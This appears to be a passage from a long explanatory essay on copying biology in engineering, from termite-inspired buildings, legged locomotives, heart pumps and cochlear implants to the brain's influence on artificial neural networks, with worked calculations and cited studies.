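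### Parts that a factory can make

Engineers can sometimes copy a biological structure in different materials. Nacre, or mother-of-pearl, consists of mineral plates half a micrometre thick in a mortar of protein and chitin, the material of insect shells. Nacre is hard to break because a crack has to wind around the plates. Perricone and colleagues describe an artificial version with plates of aluminium oxide and a mortar of graphene oxide and a synthetic polymer. The copy reached a strength of 143 megapascals, compared with 80 to 135 for natural nacre, and absorbed about five times as much energy before breaking. However, the researchers had to assemble it layer by layer, which is easier in a laboratory than in a factory.

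The electric eel is harder to copy because its mechanism depends on living cells. Thousands of layers of cells pump charged atoms into the fluid between them, and together they act as a battery. The biophysicist Michael Mayer and colleagues have made soft batteries from gels and hope eventually to add the eel's pumping proteins. Mayer told Zimmer that a battery that works like the eel's was "right now beyond our reach".

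### The Eastgate Centre

The Eastgate Centre, an office and shopping complex in Harare, Zimbabwe, stays cool without conventional air conditioning. Its architect, Mick Pearce, took the idea from termite mounds but misunderstood how they work.

In Engineering for Change's *Eastgate for students* (2021), Pearce recalls that in 1992 he saw a David Attenborough film about a Nigerian termite nest. He thought the open-topped mounds worked as chimneys, with warm air rising out of the top and drawing cooler air in at the bottom. Many researchers then held a similar view. Nautilus traces it to the Swiss entomologist Martin Lüscher, who argued in 1961 that the colony's heat kept air circulating, which cooled the nest.

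At night, fans blow outdoor air through Eastgate to cool its concrete and brick. During the day, incoming air passes through hollow concrete floors and cools before it reaches the offices. Warm air leaves through 48 brick chimneys, according to IMechE's *Nature's engineers inspire sustainable building designs*. AskNature's *Passively Cooled Building Inspired by Termite Mounds* (2021) reports that the $35 million project saved 10% of its initial cost by doing without an air-conditioning system.

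Around the time Eastgate opened in 1996, the American biologist Scott Turner was using propane and small sensors to track gases through nearly 50 termite mounds in South Africa. Nautilus reports that he found the mounds exchanged oxygen and carbon dioxide more like a lung than an air conditioner, and that wind, rather than the colony's heat, moved the air. According to Ethical Markets' *No A/C?*, Turner and the engineer Rupert Soar argued in 2008 that Pearce had relied on mistaken assumptions. Pearce now accepts this, but points out that they studied closed mounds, while Eastgate's design drew on open ones.

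Biologists have since revised the account again. King (2017), in *Termite mounds harness diurnal temperature oscillations for ventilation*, measured air flow in *Odontotermes obesus* mounds and found that the daily rise and fall of outdoor temperature drove it. Winds there were too weak to be the main cause. *Termite mound architecture and climate control*, a 2025 review, reports that nest temperatures vary by only 0 to 4°C whether or not termites live there, and that larger mounds have steadier temperatures because they store more heat. An earlier version of the review, *Climate control in termite mounds* (2024), says that a full understanding "remains elusive". It also reports that biologists have described 2,951 termite species, so Pearce may have been wrong about one kind of mound and partly right about another.

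The mistake did little harm because nobody needed termites to work out whether the building would stay cool. The pull of a chimney follows from ordinary physics. If the air inside is 5°C warmer than the air outside, a 30-metre chimney in Harare, where a cubic metre of air weighs about a kilogram, produces a pressure difference of about

1 × 9.8 × 30 × 5 ÷ 293 ≈ 5 pascals.

A three-metre mound would get a tenth of that, so chimneys work better in an office block than in a termite mound. Pearce also worked with the engineering firm Arup, which could calculate how much heat the masonry would store. Turner told Nautilus that Pearce succeeded as "a very good architect rather than a crude imitator of nature".

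Misreading biology does more damage when the organism is the main reason to expect a design to work, as it was for the swimsuit's pattern. The termites' contribution to Eastgate is also hard to judge, because they gave Pearce confidence that a building could cool itself, but builders in hot countries had long used thick walls and cool night air to keep buildings cool.

### How Vincent's group arrived at 12%

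The science writer Philip Ball complains that debates about copying nature rely too much on anecdotes. Vincent and colleagues tried to do better by measuring the similarity between biology and technology, which they put at 12%.

They started from TRIZ, which treats an invention as the resolution of a conflict between two requirements. For example, a structure can be both stiff and flexible if it is made of stiff plates hinged together, as in a suit of armour. The Russian inventor Genrich Altshuller and others studied about three million patents and reduced the solutions to 40 inventive principles. A 39-by-39 table shows which principles usually resolve each conflict.

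Vincent's group condensed the 39 headings to six (substance, structure, energy, space, time and information). Bogatyrev and Bogatyreva, who were part of the group, report in *TRIZ Evolution Trends in Biological and Technological Design Strategies* (2009) that it then analysed 500 biological phenomena covering 270 functions, with about 2,500 conflicts between them. The group sorted nature's solutions into a table with the same 36 cells as the technological one. The similarity between the two tables was 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical.

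Both tables are in the 2009 paper, so we can roughly check the result. For conflicts between one use of space and another, the technology table lists seven principles and the biology table lists five, with four in common. In 14 of the 36 cells, the tables share no principles. Across all the cells, 33 of 301 entries (11%) appear in both tables.

This is low, but it is hard to know what to compare it with. If the cells had held the same numbers of principles picked at random from the 40, about 6% of the entries would match, so biology and technology agree more often than chance. Two branches of engineering might not agree much more than biology and technology do, but the group did not publish such a comparison. The result also depends on how the researchers chose the 500 phenomena and which principle they thought each one illustrated. Bogatyrev and Bogatyreva found all 40 principles in biology,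 so biology and technology differ in which conflicts they use each principle to resolve.

In a popular article, Vincent wrote that biology and engineering solve the same problems in a similar way "only 12% of the time". That is a stronger claim than the calculation supports, because the calculation counts a principle once per cell whether it resolved one conflict or fifty. The figure also isn't a success rate for copying biology, since none of the 2,500 conflicts was an attempt to build anything. Low similarity could mean that nature uses many methods engineers haven't tried, or that most of those methods are no use to people who have metals and motors.

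Vincent's example of a trick worth trying is the way insects and their relatives sense strain, through small holes in their outer skeleton that change shape under load. Engineers usually avoid holes in highly stressed parts because cracks start there, and attach a separate strain gauge instead. Vincent says the holes are safe and considerably more sensitive. That is a good reason to study insect skeletons, and it doesn't depend on the similarity percentage.

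### Vogel's case against close imitation

Vogel thought engineers should study nature but seldom imitate it closely. In his judgement, close imitation had "no glorious history". He listed several constraints that leave organisms with designs an engineer would not choose, including evolution's lack of foresight and its limited materials.

One constraint on evolution is lock-in, where an inferior design can persist because other parts depend on it. In the human eye, for instance, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. Octopuses evolved eyes separately and have no such blind spot. Another constraint is that most body parts have several jobs. A shark's denticles protect its skin and also affect the flow of water, so their shape may not be the best one for speed. Organisms also evolve in response to predators, prey and climates that keep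 changing, so a feature may suit conditions that no longer exist.

Vogel pointed out that people have gone well beyond nature in many ways. No animal weaves cloth or spins rope from short fibres, and none has wheels and axles large enough to see. Living materials tend to be either stiff or hard to break, while many metals are both.

He still considered nature an excellent source of ideas, because it is the only other technology we can examine. Engineers usually make things stiff, but many organisms survive by bending. Doubling the wind speed quadruples the drag on a rigid, unstreamlined object. The drag on leaves, seaweeds and other flexible organisms grows with speed to a power between about 0.5 and 1.5, so doubling the speed multiplies it by about 1.4 to 2.8. An engineer could use this principle to design a sign or mast that bends in a storm, without copying the shape of a leaf.

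The constraints Vogel describes explain why a copied design may disappoint, but he did not count how often that happens, so his claim about the history of imitation is an expert's impression. It also depends on what counts as a close copy, since Velcro closely copies a burr's hooks but not the burr as a whole.

### Lists without failures

Most lists of bio-inspired inventions include only successes. Zimmer's 2025 article has eight entries, including quiet trains shaped like a kingfisher's beak and turbine blades with bumps like those on a whale's flipper. It mentions no project that started from an animal and failed. This is survivorship bias, in which the cases that are counted differ from the ones that dropped out.

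AskNature, an online catalogue of nature's solutions and the inventions they inspired, is much larger but also leaves out the number of attempts. *Innovation Inspired by Nature* counted the catalogue's innovations by sector and found 113 in materials engineering, or 26% of the total, which implies about 435 in all. Copying nature would have worked 87% of the time if those came from 500 attempts, but only about 2% of the time if they came from 20,000. Fayemi (2017) notes that relatively few documented biomimetic products have reached the market, which hints at a low success rate but doesn't give the number of attempts either.

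Some entries on these lists are also doubtful. The Nautilus article that corrects the story about termites also credits shark-like swimsuits with helping swimmers break world records. The kingfisher train reduced air pressure in tunnels by 30%, but later Japanese trains have quite differently shaped noses, which engineers refined by computer. Engineers might well have solved the problem without the bird. Lists can also miss cases where an engineer got an idea from an animal and never mentioned it.

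The same bias could affect software that searches biology for solutions. Frey and Maier (2026), in *When Spiderwebs Build Bridges*, plan to link patents with biological strategies from 21 million scientific articles. To test the system, they will remove known biomimetic inventions, enter the original problems and see whether it suggests something similar. This would show whether the system can find good ideas, but not how many bad ones it also suggests, so a program that suggested every animal for every problem would pass. A fairer test would include ideas from biology that engineers tried and abandoned. Someone would first have to collect those, perhaps by checking what became of the projects in old grant applications.

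## When the function can be had without the biological detail

Engineers who copy an organism leave most of it out. When George de Mestral invented Velcro, he copied the burr's hooks and left out the seeds, which a fastener doesn't need. It is harder to know what to leave out when every animal that performs the function has the same part, as every flying bird has feathers.

A biological detail is irrelevant if engineers can drop or replace it, keep the function, and do no worse on the result they care about. Whether a detail is irrelevant can therefore depend on the result. Aluminium wings carry passengers far better than feathered ones would, so feathers are irrelevant to an airliner. But a bird can fold its wings to land in a hedge and regrow lost feathers, and feathers might well matter to someone who wanted an aircraft that could do the same.

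An ablation is an experiment in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see whether performance depends on it. Ablations are routine with artificial neural networks, because a programmer can delete a part and train the network again. They are much harder with hearts and ears, so some of the best evidence comes from machines built for practical purposes, such as hauling coal or treating patients.

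### What a machine does, how, and with what parts

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding an information-processing machine requires describing it at three levels. The top level is what the machine computes and why. A supermarket cash register, one of his examples, adds because addition fits our rules for paying. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the bill, two piles cost the same whether the customer pays for them together or separately, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level is how the machine represents information and what procedure it follows. Cash registers usually hold numbers as decimal digits, add the right-hand column first and carry. The bottom level is the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as gears or transistors. A child adding with a pencil can follow the same procedure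 as a cash register, even though the physical parts are quite different.

If many procedures can perform the same function, and many kinds of hardware can run the same procedure, a lot of biological detail could be irrelevant. Philosophers call this one-to-many relation multiple realisability. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) recounts Hilary Putnam's 1967 argument that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain although their brains are very different. Hunger is therefore unlikely to be one particular kind of brain state, and perhaps a computer could have it too.

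The levels do constrain one another, though. Marr called them "coupled, but only loosely", and pointed out that some procedures suit some hardware better than others. In a brain, connections outnumber cells by about 10,000 to one. In the computers of his day, connections were only about as numerous as the switching elements, because engineers had to lay wires more or less flat. A brain can therefore do many things at once that a computer did better to do in turn. Marr did not think this was a fundamental difference, because a programmer can rewrite any parallel procedure as a serial one. The rewritten version gives the same answer, but not necessarily in the same time. If a million cells each take one step every thousandth of a second, a serial machine has to take

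10⁶ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁹ steps per second

to keep up. An animal chasing prey needs the answer in time, so for that result the hardware matters.

*Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) argues that brains leave less room for substitutes than Putnam supposed. Besides sending electrical pulses, neurons respond to nitric oxide that spreads through the surrounding tissue, and to ATP, a molecule that cells use both for energy and as a signal. An artificial neuron that reproduced only the electrical pulses would lack these responses. Cao doubts that anything very unlike a brain could do everything a brain does, but is agnostic or even optimistic about whether it could reproduce specific abilities under restricted conditions.

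A well-known experiment on ferrets is weaker evidence than it first seems that two different kinds of hardware can perform the same function. Researchers redirected the animals' optic nerves to a part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see to some extent. Polger reports the sceptics' reply that the ferrets saw much less well than normal ones, and that their hearing area had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of a visual area.

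Poggio, who helped Marr devise the levels of understanding, also wanted to re-emphasise the connections between them. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), he proposed two more levels, learning and evolution. Engineers who know how to make a machine learn to recognise objects can reproduce that ability without knowing what procedure the machine ends up using. Learning might therefore let them skip the hard step of abstracting a principle.

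### Legs for locomotives

In the early 1810s war had made horses and their feed expensive in Britain, and colliery owners wanted steam engines to haul their coal. Many engineers feared that smooth iron wheels would spin on smooth iron rails. William Hedley, who managed Wylam Colliery near Newcastle, recalled that practical men thought an engine on level track could pull only its own weight. To avoid this supposed problem, John Blenkinsop used a toothed rail in 1811, and the Chapmans used a chain laid along the track in 1812. In 1813 William Brunton, an engineer at the Butterley ironworks in Derbyshire, patented a locomotive with legs.

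Brunton's engine rolled on unpowered wheels while two jointed legs at the back took turns to push it. Wood, in *A practical treatise on rail-roads, and interior communication in general*, describes feet with short prongs to stop them slipping, broad enough not to damage the road. Grace's Guide's *William Brunton* reproduces a letter of 1850 in which Brunton recalled that each step was six feet long and that the lower leg slanted 20 to 30 degrees from upright. A leg that pushes along its own length at 25 degrees from upright lifts the engine with

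1 ÷ tan 25° ≈ 2.1 pounds

for every pound of forward push. Brunton did find that the engine tended to rise off the rails, and he held it down by chaining the first waggon to it at an angle. A horse needs the upward push, because its legs have to hold it up as well as move it along. The locomotive already had wheels to hold it up.

The legs did work. According to Brunton's obituary, the engine hauled loads up a slope of 1 in 36 at Newbottle Colliery throughout the winter of 1814. It later exploded and killed thirteen people, but this happened because the boiler failed, so it isn't evidence against using legs.

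Locos in Profile's *Pre-1825 Locomotives* reports that converting the five-mile line at Wylam to a toothed rail would have cost £8,000, so Hedley had good reason to find out whether wheels really slipped. According to his own account, given in the Hopkin Thomas Project's *William Hedley*, he built a carriage whose wheels men turned by handles, standing on platforms hung from the carriage so that they never touched the ground. He loaded it with known weights of iron, hitched coal waggons behind it, and noted the point at which its wheels turned without moving it forward. He repeated this with different weights and numbers of waggons, and the ratio between carriage and load stayed the same.

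A constant ratio is what we should expect if grip is proportional to weight. The wheels start to slip when

grip × engine weight = resistance × (engine weight + load).

Suppose an engine's wheels can push with a force of 15% of the weight on them, a modest figure for iron on iron, and a train on level track needs a pull of 1% of its weight. The engine can then haul 0.15 ÷ 0.01 − 1 = 14 times its own weight. On Brunton's slope of 1 in 36, the pull needed rises to about 3.8% of the train's weight, and the load falls to about three times the engine's weight. Hedley's locomotive was soon pulling eight loaded waggons at four to five miles an hour.

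Hedley wrote his account to defend his claim to priority over George Stephenson, so he may have exaggerated how new the discovery was. The Industrial Railway Record (1975) prints letters from 1804 in which Richard Trevithick describes a five-ton engine in South Wales that hauled ten tons of iron and 70 men nine miles on smooth wheels. The engine also climbed a slope of 1 in 18 with empty waggons. But it kept breaking the cast-iron track, and one witness wrote that people considered the experiment a failure. Other engineers worried about grip for another eight years.

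Copying the horse probably contributed little to Brunton's mistake. Blenkinsop and the Chapmans made the same mistake about grip without copying an animal. Brunton may not have been thinking mainly of slipping, since the Science Museum Group's *Autograph letter from William Brunton, Engineer* records that in April 1813 he also explained how to fit the legs to canal boats. Grip does matter to railways, because smooth wheels slip on steep enough track, but legs have turned out to be unnecessary. Ordinary railways can climb gradients of about 10% at most, and the steepest mountain railway, at 48%, uses a toothed rail.

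### Pumps without a pulse

A heart pumps in beats because muscle can only pull, and must relax while the chamber refills. Early left ventricular assist devices, which are implanted pumps that move blood from a failing heart's main pumping chamber into the aorta, the body's largest artery, also pumped in beats. In the HeartMate XVE, a motor pushed a plate against a flexible chamber, and valves kept the blood moving one way. Its successor, the HeartMate II, moves blood in a continuous stream with a small rotor that spins at 6,000 to 10,000 revolutions per minute. The rotor is the only moving part, as *Current state-of-the-art of device therapy for advanced heart failure* explains. Because the flow is continuous, patients have no pulse that a doctor can feel.

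In 2009 Slaughter and colleagues published a trial that assigned 200 patients with end-stage heart failure to one pump or the other at random. *Advancements in left ventricular assist devices to prevent pump thrombosis* gives the results after two years:

| Result | Continuous flow (134 patients) | Pulsatile flow (66 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a disabling stroke or an operation to repair or replace the pump | 46% | 11% |
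| Survival | 58% | 24% |

Patients with the continuous-flow pump also had fewer infections, less right-sided heart failure and fewer heart rhythm disturbances. Stroke rates did not differ significantly, and quality of life improved in both groups.

The trial showed that a pump without a pulse could keep more patients alive than one with a pulse, which mattered most to patients choosing between the two. It did not isolate the effect of the pulse, because the newer pump was also smaller, simpler and more durable. A pulse might have helped patients in some way that these other advantages outweighed.

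Doctors then found problems they had not anticipated. Barić (2014), in *Why pulsatility still matters*, describes leaking of the aortic valve and acquired von Willebrand syndrome, a bleeding disorder. The valve problem follows fairly directly from steady flow. A healthy heart opens the aortic valve with every beat, but a continuous-flow pump can keep the pressure in the aorta so high that the valve stays shut, and over time it may stop closing properly. The bleeding disorder probably has a different cause. Von Willebrand factor is a long protein that helps blood clot, and the forces near a fast rotor stretch it out so that an enzyme can cut it up. A gentler rotor might therefore reduce bleeding without restoring the pulse.

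A trial of a newer pump with a magnetically suspended rotor gives this some support. *A Novel Magnetically Levitated Intrapericardial Left Ventricular Assist System* reports that two of 50 patients bled in the gut over two years and 86% survived without a disabling stroke or a replacement pump. But the trial had no comparison group, and 50 patients are too few to settle the question.

People can live for years with very little pulse. *Circulatory support exceeding five years with a continuous-flow left ventricular assist device* (Schmitto, Hanke and colleagues, 2015) describes four patients who did so for more than five years, including one who had switched from a pulsatile pump. But the researchers chose these patients because they had lived that long. Most patients' own hearts also still beat weakly, so the flow is not perfectly steady, and these cases don't show whether a body could do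 without any pulse.

### Speech through a few channels

The cochlea, the coiled part of the inner ear, sorts sound by frequency. High notes shake one end of a long membrane the most, low notes shake the other end the most, and about 3,500 hair cells along the membrane turn the movement into nerve signals. A cochlear implant bypasses the membrane and hair cells and stimulates the nerve with electrodes.

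The first clinical cochlear implant sent the whole sound wave through a single channel. *Neural Prosthetics* recounts that clinicians went ahead despite the misgivings of prominent scientists, and ignored what the scientists knew about the cochlea. Patients could not understand speech with the implant, but they could hear the rhythm and loudness of speech, which helped them lip-read. The scientists were right that frequency mattered, but the implant was useful even without separating frequencies.

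Research groups then placed several electrodes along the cochlea so different frequencies could again reach different parts of the nerve. In 1991 Blake Wilson and colleagues reported that patients understood speech better when the electrodes sent brief pulses one at a time, so currents from neighbouring electrodes no longer mixed. *Neural Prosthetics* argues that designers could have worked out such principles from biophysics and saved two decades of expensive trial and error.

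A modern cochlear implant splits sound into frequency bands and tracks the rise and fall of each band's loudness, called its envelope. It uses each envelope to set the strength of the pulses at one electrode and discards the faster vibrations within the band. Researchers can simulate this for people with normal hearing by using each envelope to control the loudness of a band of noise. When Robert Shannon and colleagues did this in 1995, listeners recognised speech well with only three bands.

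Later experiments showed that the number of channels a listener needs depends on the task. The table combines figures from *Relative Contributions of Spectral and Temporal Cues to Korean Phoneme Recognition*, *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface* and *Cantonese Tone Identification in Three Temporal Cues*.

| Task or system | Frequency channels |
|---|---|
| Simple sentences in quiet | 3 to 4 |
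| More complex speech in noise | 30 or more |
| Hearing pitches combined with other tones | 32 to 64, without overlap |
| Recent implant processors | 8 to 20 |
| Healthy ear | 50 to 100 independent channels |

Speech also remains recognisable when the envelopes carry only changes slower than about 20 cycles per second, and 40 numbers per second are enough to record each one. Four channels therefore need about 160 numbers per second, compared with 44,100 for a CD-quality recording. Listeners can manage with so little partly because they know the language and can fill in what is missing, so the inner ear's detail may be irrelevant here only because the brain makes up for it.

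More than 700,000 people have received cochlear implants, and users can understand up to 90% of the words in sentences in clear conditions, according to *Differential weighting of temporal envelope cues from the low-frequency region*. They have much more trouble in noise, and many researchers think the missing fine structure is part of the reason. With few channels, a voice and the noise around it often fall into the same band, and the implant passes on only their combined loudness.

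Adding electrodes does not fully solve this, because current spreads through the fluid of the cochlea and neighbouring electrodes excite some of the same nerve fibres. In one experiment, people with normal hearing recognised speech much better when researchers reduced the overlap between channels but kept the number of channels fixed. Twenty electrodes may therefore give a patient fewer than twenty useful channels.

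Losing fine pitch harms music more than English speech, because melody and harmony depend on pitch. In some languages, the meaning of a word does too. The Cantonese syllable *fu* can mean man, bitter, rich, symbol, woman or carry, depending on its tone. A designer who tested an implant only on English sentences in a quiet room could conclude that fine pitch was irrelevant, which is false for ordinary Cantonese conversation.

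### Why the answer usually comes late

To find out whether a biological detail matters, engineers should first decide which result counts and how much loss they would accept. They can then compare two systems that do the job, one with the detail and one without, that are otherwise as similar as possible. The comparison should include the hardest conditions the machine will face and last long enough for slow damage to show. The experiments with bands of noise meet most of these requirements, because researchers could change the number of channels and leave everything else alone.

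The test needs a working substitute, so it usually can't guide the people trying to build the first one. Taking a part out of an animal doesn't give the same information. A horse without legs can't pull a coal waggon, which shows only that something must do the legs' job, not that a locomotive needs legs.

Failed substitutes are also hard to interpret. One success can prove that a detail is unnecessary for a particular result, but even many failures may only mean that nobody has found the right substitute. When patients couldn't understand speech through a single channel, the cause might have been the missing hair cells, the missing map of frequencies or a badly designed electrode. Trevithick's wheels gripped well enough, but the broken track made the whole trial look like a failure.

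Some biological features also have functions that nobody notices until the features are gone. Doctors could learn how steady blood flow affects the aortic valve only after patients had lived with it for long enough, and patients lived that long because the continuous-flow pump was better.

Hedley got his answer before he had a locomotive, using a hand-cranked carriage and some scrap iron. He could do this because the doubt was about a single force, which he could measure separately and compare with the force a train needs. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the brain. People who say that AGI will need neurons that fire in pulses, or that an emulation of a brain can ignore signalling by ATP, are guessing how a machine that nobody has built would behave.

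## What artificial neural networks took from the brain and left out

Artificial neural networks began as a simplified copy of nerve cells, and nearly all of today's leading AI systems run on them. Experts disagree about how much AI owes to biology. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), all then at the AI company DeepMind, argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that AI's two main branches both have roots in neuroscience. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concluded that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely, and that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. Both could be right about different parts of a network, so it helps to consider each part separately.

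### The simplified neuron

A neuron receives signals from other neurons through thousands of junctions called synapses. Some signals push it towards firing and others hold it back. If the push is strong enough, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down its output fibre. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts reduced this to a unit that adds up its inputs and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. They showed that networks of such units could compute logical functions.

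Those units could not learn. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, which could. It multiplies each input x by an adjustable weight w, which plays the part of a synapse's strength, and fires if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > threshold.

If the perceptron doesn't fire when it should, each weight goes up by the size of its input, and if it fires when it shouldn't, each weight goes down by that amount. Rosenblatt built a machine that followed this rule, with 400 light sensors to supply the inputs and motors that turned dials to change the weights. The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

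A single unit can't learn some very simple rules. Suppose it should fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both inputs off, the total is zero, so the threshold can't be below zero. Each weight has to exceed the threshold by itself, so the two together exceed it too, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. A network with another layer of units can follow the rule, but Rosenblatt had no good way to train the extra layer, because nobody knows in advance what its units should output.

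The method that eventually trained such networks works by calculating how much a small change in each weight would alter the output. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 is useless for this, since almost any small change leaves its output unchanged. Designers replaced the jump with a smooth curve, and later often with a rule that outputs the weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The all-or-nothing pulse was perhaps the most lifelike feature of McCulloch and Pitts's unit, and it was one of the first that designers dropped. Modern networks still use the weighted sum, which accounts for most of their arithmetic.

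### Local receptive fields

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single cells in the part of a cat's brain that handles vision. Cells they called simple responded to light in one small region of the cat's view, the cell's receptive field. Light in one part of the field excited the cell and light in a neighbouring part inhibited it, so many of these cells responded best to a bar or an edge at a particular angle. Other cells, which they called complex, responded to such a bar or edge anywhere within a somewhat larger area.

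In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a program for recognising patterns, by stacking layers of units modelled on these two types. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten digits. Its descendants, convolutional networks, dominated computer vision for most of the 2010s.

Convolutional networks are also built on the assumption that all the units in a set look for the same pattern in different places, so the units can share one set of weights. This is false of the brain. Gershman went back to the 1959 recordings and found that simple cells are not shifted copies of one another. Their receptive fields had different shapes and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Thirty-six cells responded to only one eye, and nine responded to either.

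Weight sharing saves far more than local fields do. Take an image of 200 by 200 pixels and a layer with one unit for each of the 40,000 pixels:

| Design | Weights in the layer |
|---|---|
| Every unit sees the whole image | 40,000 × 40,000 = 1.6 billion |
| Every unit sees a patch of 10 by 10 pixels | 40,000 × 100 = 4 million |
| Every unit sees a patch, and all share their weights | 100 |

Connecting each unit to only a small patch of the image, as in the cat's visual cortex, reduces the number of weights by a factor of 400. Using the same weights for every patch, which the cat's cortex doesn't do, reduces it by another factor of 40,000. A real layer looks for many patterns at once, perhaps 64, but still needs only 6,400 weights. With fewer weights to set, a network needs fewer training examples. A brain can't easily share weights because every synapse is a separate physical object, whereas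 a program can reuse the same stored number any number of times.

Later designers dropped much of the local wiring too. In 2020 researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer. A transformer is a type of network, first developed for translating text, in which every piece of the input can draw information from every other piece. The vision version cuts an image into square patches, and even its first layer can relate patches at opposite corners. When the researchers trained it on 1.3 million images, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. When they trained it on 300 million, it scored higher. Local wiring had apparently built in information about images that a network could also learn from enough examples.

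Vision transformers have only partly replaced convolution. In 2023 DeepMind researchers trained convolutional networks with about as much compute as the best vision transformers had used, and the two performed about equally well. Vision transformers also still process each image patch as a unit, using the same weights for every patch. They have relaxed the biological restriction to local receptive fields but kept weight sharing, which was never biological.

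### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards instead of from examples of correct answers. The reward often comes long after the choice that earned it, which makes it hard to know which choices to repeat. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, gets round this by learning from changes in the program's own predictions. A chess player doesn't have to wait for checkmate to regret a move, because the position already looks worse. The program keeps an estimate V of the reward that will follow each situation. After every step it calculates

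prediction error = reward + V(new situation) − V(old situation)

and adjusts V(old situation) to remove part of the error. (Most versions also count later rewards for slightly less.)

Suppose a light comes on a second before a monkey gets juice worth 1 unit of reward. At first V(light) is 0, so the error when the juice arrives is 1. If each trial removes half the error, V(light) rises to 0.5, then 0.75, and approaches 1. The juice then causes almost no error, but the light now causes one because nothing predicted it. If the juice doesn't come, the error at that moment is 0 − 1 = −1.

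Neurons that release dopamine behave much like this. Wolfram Schultz had recorded them in monkeys, and in 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out the similarity. The cells fired more for unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that the light predicted juice, they fired for the light instead, and they went quiet if the juice didn't arrive on time. The algorithm was about a decade old by then, and it explained results that had puzzled people who thought of dopamine as a signal of pleasure.

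So the biology of dopamine can't have inspired temporal-difference learning, but the behaviour of animals may have. Hassabis and colleagues call the algorithm and research on animal behaviour "inextricably intertwined", and point to second-order conditioning. An animal first learns that a bell means food, then that a light means the bell. It will respond to the light even though the light never came with food. Temporal-difference learning predicts this because a rise in predicted reward works like a reward.

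Gershman thinks research on animal conditioning had only a weak influence on the temporal-difference algorithm. Sutton and Barto wrote about conditioning in 1981 and 1990, drawing on largely the same experiments, but only the later work includes the algorithm. If the animal data had been enough to suggest it, they would have had it in 1981. Between the two works, they worked out what problem a learner has to solve. This argument is good but not conclusive, because the data could have been necessary without being sufficient. Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program is better evidence that engineers could have managed without the animal data, because it already adjusted its assessment of a position to match its assessment of later ones.

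### Experience replay

The case that replay was borrowed from the brain is weaker still. In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) trained a program to find food and avoid enemies in a simulated world. Existing methods learned from each experience once and then discarded it. Lin considered this wasteful because some experiences are rare and others, such as injuries, are harmful to repeat. Lin's program stored the situation, action, next situation and reward from each experience and trained on them repeatedly.

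Replay works even better in reverse order, which follows from the formula above. If a program reaches a reward after ten steps it has never taken before and replays them in order, only the last step gains value on the first pass, and the first step gains none until the tenth. If it replays them backwards, all ten steps gain value in one pass.

In 2015 DeepMind used replay in a program that learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels. Hassabis and colleagues write that theories of memory "directly inspired" the method. In these theories, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new events quickly and replays them during sleep and rest to train the slower-learning cortex. The best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats came out in 1994, two years after Lin's paper. The method already existed when DeepMind chose it, and Lin had given a purely practical reason for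 it, though DeepMind's researchers, who know best, may well have had the hippocampus in mind.

The theory of memory also came partly from work on artificial networks, which tend to forget an old task when they learn a new one. Hassabis and colleagues explain that the theory's proposers were trying to solve this problem.

### Backpropagation and the brain

Backpropagation is the method that made it practical to train networks with several layers, and it became widely known in 1986. It works out how much each weight contributed to an error by starting at the output and moving backwards. The smallest possible example has an input x, one unit in the middle and one output:

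middle = w₁ × x, output = w₂ × middle.

Let x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, so that the output is 6. If it should have been 5, the error is 1. Raising w₂ changes the output in proportion to the value of the middle unit, which is 2, so the correction for w₂ is 1 × 2 = 2. Raising w₁ changes the output through w₂, so the correction for w₁ is 1 × 3 × 1 = 3. Subtracting a hundredth of each correction changes w₁ to 1.97 and w₂ to 2.98, which lowers the output to about 5.87. Training a large network repeats this process for billions of weights over many batches of examples.

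The correction to w₁ depends on w₂, which is hard to reconcile with biology. In a brain, w₁ and w₂ would be the strengths of two different synapses, with w₂ further on. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* explains that real synapses change in response to local signals, such as the activity of the two neurons they connect. To follow the algorithm, a brain would need return connections exactly as strong as the forward ones. Pairs of cortical neurons connect in both directions more often than chance would predict, but not always.

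Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, raised this sort of objection early. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) called most such networks unrealistic in important respects. Backpropagation, for example, would require errors to travel quickly backwards along a neuron's output fibre, and nothing suggested that they do. Quanta Magazine (2021) quotes Crick's judgement that the brain was unlikely to use backpropagation at all, but engineers kept using it because it worked.

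Some researchers since Crick have looked for ways a brain could do something similar. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, dropped the requirement for matching return connections and sent the errors back through fixed random weights. If we used 0.5 in place of w₂ in the small example, the correction to w₁ would be 0.5 instead of 3, which is too small but in the right direction. A random weight will sometimes give a correction in the wrong direction, but as the network trains, its forward weights come to roughly agree with the random ones. This worked on fairly easy tasks. In 2018, a group that included Lillicrap tried it and related methods on ImageNet, a large and difficult set of photographs, and these methods did far worse than ordinary backpropagation.

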